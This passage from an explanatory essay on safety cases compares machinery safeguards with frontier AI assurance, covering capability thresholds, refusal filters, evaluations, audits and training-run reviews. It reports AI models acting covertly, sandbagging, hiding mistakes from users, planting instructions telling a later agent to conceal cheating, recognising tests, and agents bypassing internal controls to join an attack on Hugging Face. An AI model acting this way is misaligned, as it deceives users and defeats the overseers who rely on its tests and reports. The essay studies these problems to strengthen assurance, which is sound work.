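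In their article for KAN, Adler and Kläs propose changing the rules so that regulators concentrate on the top-level claims in a safety case and leave the lower levels to developers, since a detailed requirement may contribute nothing to the safety of a particular product. This would bring the law closer to the risk-based approach it is named for. It would also make it harder to avoid setting a limit on injuries, because a top-level claim that a guard is "sufficiently safe" cannot be checked until someone has said how many injuries are too many. Safety cases are still rare in machinery, however. Wolny and colleagues find that the sector's main safety standards do not provide for them, and that even a developer who follows the available guidance cannot be sure a notified body will accept the argument.

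## General-purpose AI models

A notified body that examines the machine guard knows what the guard has to do and which hall it will be used in. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no comparably specific task. Developers train it on vast amounts of text, mostly to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry or operate a web browser. People in the field call the most capable of these "frontier" models.

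*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and gives several reasons why the usual safety argument no longer works on its own. Developers discover many of a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. The model's behaviour also depends on the wording of a request and on the tools and documents that a company connects to it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot freeze the version it has assured, because the supplier may change the model without notice.

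Suppose the factory connects a general-purpose model to its maintenance records so that technicians can ask it questions. A counter at the entrance can record every demand on the guard, but demands on the assistant are harder to define. Technicians will ask it about bolts and lubricants, and also about a skin rash, a tax form, or how to keep the machine running with the door open. Until the factory decides which uses it allows, nobody can draw a random sample of demands, and the probability of failure on demand has no fixed meaning.

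### Capability thresholds

The guard's risk analysis multiplied a rate of entries by a chance of injury. There is no record from which to estimate similar figures for an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon, so developers have largely replaced the permitted failure rate with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to particular safeguards.

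OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of model capability. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires sufficient safeguards before deployment. It reaches "Critical" if it could create unprecedented pathways to severe harm, in which case OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI applies these levels to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

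A threshold works much like an integrity level. It sets how much protection a developer needs, but whether a model reaches it does not show how likely harm is. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its summary does not quantify that phrase. OpenAI also prioritizes a risk only if it is measurable and meets other criteria. This is practical, but a danger can be serious before anyone knows how to measure it. OpenAI puts some of these harder-to-measure risks in a separate research category, including sandbagging, in which a model intentionally underperforms.

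Thresholds can still change what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have a Critical level of cyber capability. It required its strictest security for work on them and kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until it had moved them to better protected systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run also remained on hold at that point, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI treated an uncertain measurement cautiously by acting on the possibility that Astra had reached the threshold. It formally placed Astra at the Critical level in September.

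Each company writes its own thresholds and judges its own models against them. OpenAI later proposed that developers share a set of thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. One proposed measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), points out that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the first check. Perplexity may track general progress, but it does not measure how much a model would help someone who wants to cause harm.

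When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it used capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, Anthropic judged that the model had reached one threshold but not the next. A developer can argue that a model below a threshold lacks the dangerous ability, but once the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient.

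### Lacking an ability and being kept from using it

Lee and colleagues give a model sentence for each argument. In the first, the system cannot cause serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it. In the second, the system could cause serious harm but restrictions prevent it, nobody will modify it to remove them, and nobody will steal its parameters. The evidence differs accordingly:

| | The model lacks the ability | The safeguards suffice |
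|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Tests in which skilled people try hard to draw out the ability, with good tools and further training | Attacks on filters and access limits, security tests, and records of how quickly staff respond to alarms |
| Main assumption | The testers got as much out of the model as a determined misuser could | Real attackers will not do much better than the testers |
| Observation that defeats it | A user succeeds with a better prompt or a new tool | Someone gets round the filters or copies the parameters |

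A poor result in an ability test is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability if the testers made little effort to elicit it. A model that fails to plan a cyberattack when asked once, in one sentence, may do better for a user who gives it a code editor and a week of computing time. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, would also weaken this evidence.

Lee and colleagues also count refusal as an "intrinsic" limit, alongside inability, when it comes from the model's own training. In a safety case, it is better to separate the two, because a model that refuses to explain how to disable the light curtain may still be able to give the explanation, and further training or a cleverly worded request may elicit it. Refusal is a safeguard and needs the evidence in the right-hand column.

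Attackers also choose the requests they send to a misuse safeguard, so those requests are not a random sample. Suppose a filter stops 99 dangerous requests out of 100. If a person can try 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. The developer could lower this probability by suspending the account after the third blocked request, and an attacker could raise it by learning from each failure. The percentage of requests blocked in a test does not account for either effect, so the assurance argument has to include how many attempts an attacker gets.

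An inability argument is simpler, since it needs no claims about filters, staff or thieves. But it works only while a model lacks the ability in question, and models steadily gain such abilities as AI progresses. Astra's classification ruled out this argument for cybersecurity, where OpenAI now has to rely on safeguards.

### Evaluations and recognised tests

An evaluation scores a model's answers or actions on a set of tasks. The scores are product-based evidence, and they rely on the model behaving in the test as it does in use. A general-purpose model may behave differently, because its training data includes a great deal about AI testing and a test scenario can contain clues that it is a test.

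In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI measured how much this could matter. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a task, in more than 180 test environments that differed from those used in training. They compared two OpenAI models before and after training that taught the models to reason about a written set of rules against such behaviour:

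| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| o4-mini | 8.7 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

In rare cases, the trained models still misbehaved seriously. Some ignored the rules, and a few invented new principles or badly misrepresented the existing ones.

The researchers also read the models' chains of thought, the text they produce while working towards an answer. Explicit discussion of being in an evaluation appeared in 2.3 per cent of samples from o3 and 0.9 per cent from o4-mini, and it became more common with the extra training. Apollo Research therefore accepts that the models' better recognition of tests could explain part of the improvement.

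A simple calculation shows how large that part could be. Let *a* be the share of tests that the trained model recognises, and suppose it never acts covertly in those. If *u* is its rate of covert action when it doesn't recognise a test, the measured rate is

*r* = (1 − *a*) × *u*

With a measured rate of 0.4 per cent, *u* is 0.8 per cent if the model recognises half the tests and 4 per cent if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises 97 per cent, *u* is about 13 per cent, the same as before training. So recognition would have to be nearly universal to account for the whole fall. The chains of thought suggest recognition is much rarer, but they give only a lower bound, because a model can respond to a clue without producing any text about it.

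More tests of the same kind cannot settle this, but testers can make scenarios more realistic or, better, measure behaviour in real use.

Field data can also be incomplete. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports on unexpected behaviour, including models that hid mistakes from users and one that inserted instructions telling a later agent to conceal cheating. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI warned against treating the reports as evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. They describe a few cases but do not give the number of occasions on which a case could have occurred. OpenAI had also acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, so the number of known cases depended partly on outside scrutiny. Waymo's crash figures are more informative because Waymo reports both crashes and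 miles driven.

### Developers' frameworks and outside audits

Most of the process evidence comes from frontier safety policies, in which companies describe how they will test their models and respond to the results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies and found that in the early ones, companies said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

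Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI later wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to connect its procedures to Californian law and the EU's AI Act. This second framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, some that it uses only internally.

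Lee and colleagues reduce the corresponding argument to two statements: the system adheres to the developer's safety framework, and no system that adheres to it poses an unacceptable risk. This has the same form as Holloway's argument from a sufficient set of properties. An audit can establish only the first statement. Nobody has shown that the second is true for any frontier framework, and the companies revise their frameworks as they learn, which suggests that they don't consider the current versions sufficient.

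Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. Until then, outside scrutiny depends heavily on what developers choose to share. In one example, OpenAI mistakenly gave the automated graders that award scores in some of its reinforcement learning access to the models' chains of thought. If a grader penalises suspicious text, a model may learn to omit it without behaving any better, which makes reading the chain of thought less useful for monitoring.

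OpenAI analysed the consequences of accidentally grading its models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and let Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, comment on the analysis. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis and mentions that Anthropic had made the same mistake. An auditor who read only the two companies' safety policies would have had no reason to suspect the error. To catch such an error, an audit needs access to training code and records, and staff who understand them.

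### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want stronger assurance than tests and procedures can provide. Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI's outputs satisfy the specification according to the world model. The result would be a property-based argument about the AI's effects on the world, which is far broader than a proof about a network's outputs for a region of inputs.

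The specification for the factory's assistant, for example, might be that no answer leads to an injury. To prove this, the world model would have to describe how a tired technician reads an ambiguous sentence, which tool is within reach and whether a colleague has already switched the power back on. Any of these can turn a correct answer into an accident. This is the same problem the guard's makers had in defining a person in pixels, but on a much larger scale.

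In its sketches of safety cases for advanced AI, Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" and asks instead for a clear, checkable argument, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

Supporters can reply that a world model may be incomplete. It can assign probabilities, err on the side of caution and cover a single task, such as controlling a pump. This is a good reply for the pump, but limiting the world model to one task gives up the generality that makes general-purpose AI models attractive. It also leaves open what happens when someone uses the same AI model for anything else.

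Narrower proofs about a model's surroundings are more realistic. Lee and colleagues give the example that an AI system without external network access cannot send sensitive data out. The reasoning is sound, but it applies only if the actual computers have no such access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed internal controls and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concludes from this that it should not rely on sandboxing, the isolation of a model from other systems, as its only protection. It now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training environment. These attempts test whether the isolation works in practice, which a proof about the intended design cannot do.

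### A template for comparative claims

Because abilities emerge after training and the models keep changing, researchers have begun to adapt the safety case. Lee and colleagues provide reusable patterns for four situations: developers discover hazards during testing, nobody has a reliable standard of correct behaviour, the system keeps changing, or several thresholds apply at once. In the second pattern, developers argue that a new system is at least as safe as whatever does the job now.

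Suppose the factory's technicians have so far telephoned a helpline staffed by engineers. An invented case for replacing it with the assistant could use the pattern as follows:

| Part of the pattern | In the factory's case |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The assistant is at least as safe as the helpline for maintenance questions |
| Comparison | Both answer the same questions, and experts mark dangerous answers without knowing the source |
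| Predictability | The assistant gives the same advice when a technician rewords a question |
| Capability | It follows the lock-out rules in difficult test cases |
| Interactive tests | It stays safe when a tester presses it for a shortcut |
| Risk | The difference between the systems is below a limit set in advance, with stated confidence |
| Choice of comparator | The factory explains why the helpline is a fair standard |

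Suppose the factory allows the assistant's rate of dangerous answers to exceed the helpline's by at most 0.5 percentage points. In a test with 2,000 questions, the helpline gives 20 dangerous answers and the assistant gives 22. The measured difference is 0.1 points, but the 95 per cent upper limit on the difference is about 0.6, so the test doesn't show that the assistant meets the requirement. If the same proportions appeared with 10,000 questions, the upper limit would be about 0.3, and the test would show that the assistant meets it.

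The pattern combines the three kinds of measurement into one index. The factory would do better to keep the rate of dangerous answers separate, because an assistant can give the same wrong advice every time, and a gain in consistency could then hide a rise in dangerous answers.

Small increases can also add up over successive updates. If the factory compares each new version with the previous one and allows the rate to rise by 0.5 percentage points each time, ten updates could raise it from 1 to 6 per cent, even though each update would pass. Comparing every version with the original helpline prevents this.

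Even a successful comparison shows only that the assistant is no worse than the incumbent. Railway law requires a reference system that has already proved acceptably safe, whereas this pattern is meant for cases where nobody has rigorously validated the incumbent. One of Lee and colleagues' examples goes further: it involves accepting a new language model as safe because it matches widely used ones on safety benchmarks. That inference holds only if the widely used models are safe and the benchmarks measure what matters in the new setting.

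### Safety cases for training runs

The factory can make its safety case before the assistant goes into use. Frontier models may be dangerous earlier, because an agent in training can already run code and may reach other systems. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case.

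The documentation would cover three layers: training that discourages misconduct, containment of the model, and live monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set limits at which this blocks further progress. Graders should not see the chains of thought. An article in Chinese by Bu (卜), *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the company would review the argument:

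1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
5. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time.
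6. If a new finding could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company activates a plan to pause every run affected.

The dissent report makes someone responsible for finding defeaters, which partly addresses Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. But that person still works for the same company and may hope that the run succeeds. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check the case, which could matter more than the number of internal vetoes.

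The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. It focuses on what the documentation must discuss and who must approve it. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about the containment and alarms and still disagree about whether the run should go ahead, because nobody has set an acceptable level of risk.

By November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it moved to customers. It also said it now trained frontier models without live internet access. An outsider would need to see a safety case, the dissent report and the reply to judge whether the procedure ever stops a run that managers want to continue.

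### Does the analogy with safety engineering hold?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers use safety cases to explain why they consider a decision to develop or deploy a model safe enough. The strongest reason to borrow the method from other industries is that companies make these decisions anyway. A capability test, a filter and a promise of monitoring can together look impressive without a written argument, even if all three depend on the model failing to recognise a test. In a safety case, the developer has to state that dependence, and a reviewer can then challenge it. Engineers in other industries also have long experience with overconfident arguments, and AI developers could avoid repeating their mistakes.

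Sceptics can point out that this experience comes from systems their designers understood. Engineers can list the ways a brake may fail, but a general-purpose model can show new functions when a request is reworded. Aviation standards draw on decades of service with similar aircraft, while a new frontier model may differ from its predecessor in exactly the abilities that matter. OpenAI cites the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why its safety cases may not become as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. A safety case that uses the same headings could therefore make a guess look like an engineering calculation.

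Lee and colleagues answer part of this. AI differs from earlier systems in when uncertainty appears, since much of it surfaces only during evaluation and use. Uncertainty itself is not new, as traditional safety cases already handle probabilities, human operators and changing conditions. They conclude that a safety case has to change along with the model and draw on live measurements. But continual revision helps only if the early warnings are mild. It suits the factory's assistant, whose bad advice a technician may notice and report, but offers much less protection against a harm that could be catastrophic the first time it happens.

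*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) observes that the debate about how to build these safety cases is still young. Its definition of a safety case refers to deployment "in a given context", and much of the difficulty is in specifying that context. The analogy is strongest where someone can do so. The factory can restrict its assistant to quoting approved maintenance instructions, deny it any connection to the machine's controls and send every other question to an engineer. The factory then has an operating domain again, in which it can count demands and test the failure rate. The developer who sells the underlying model to thousands of such customers, and to anyone else with an account, cannot rely on an equivalent restriction.
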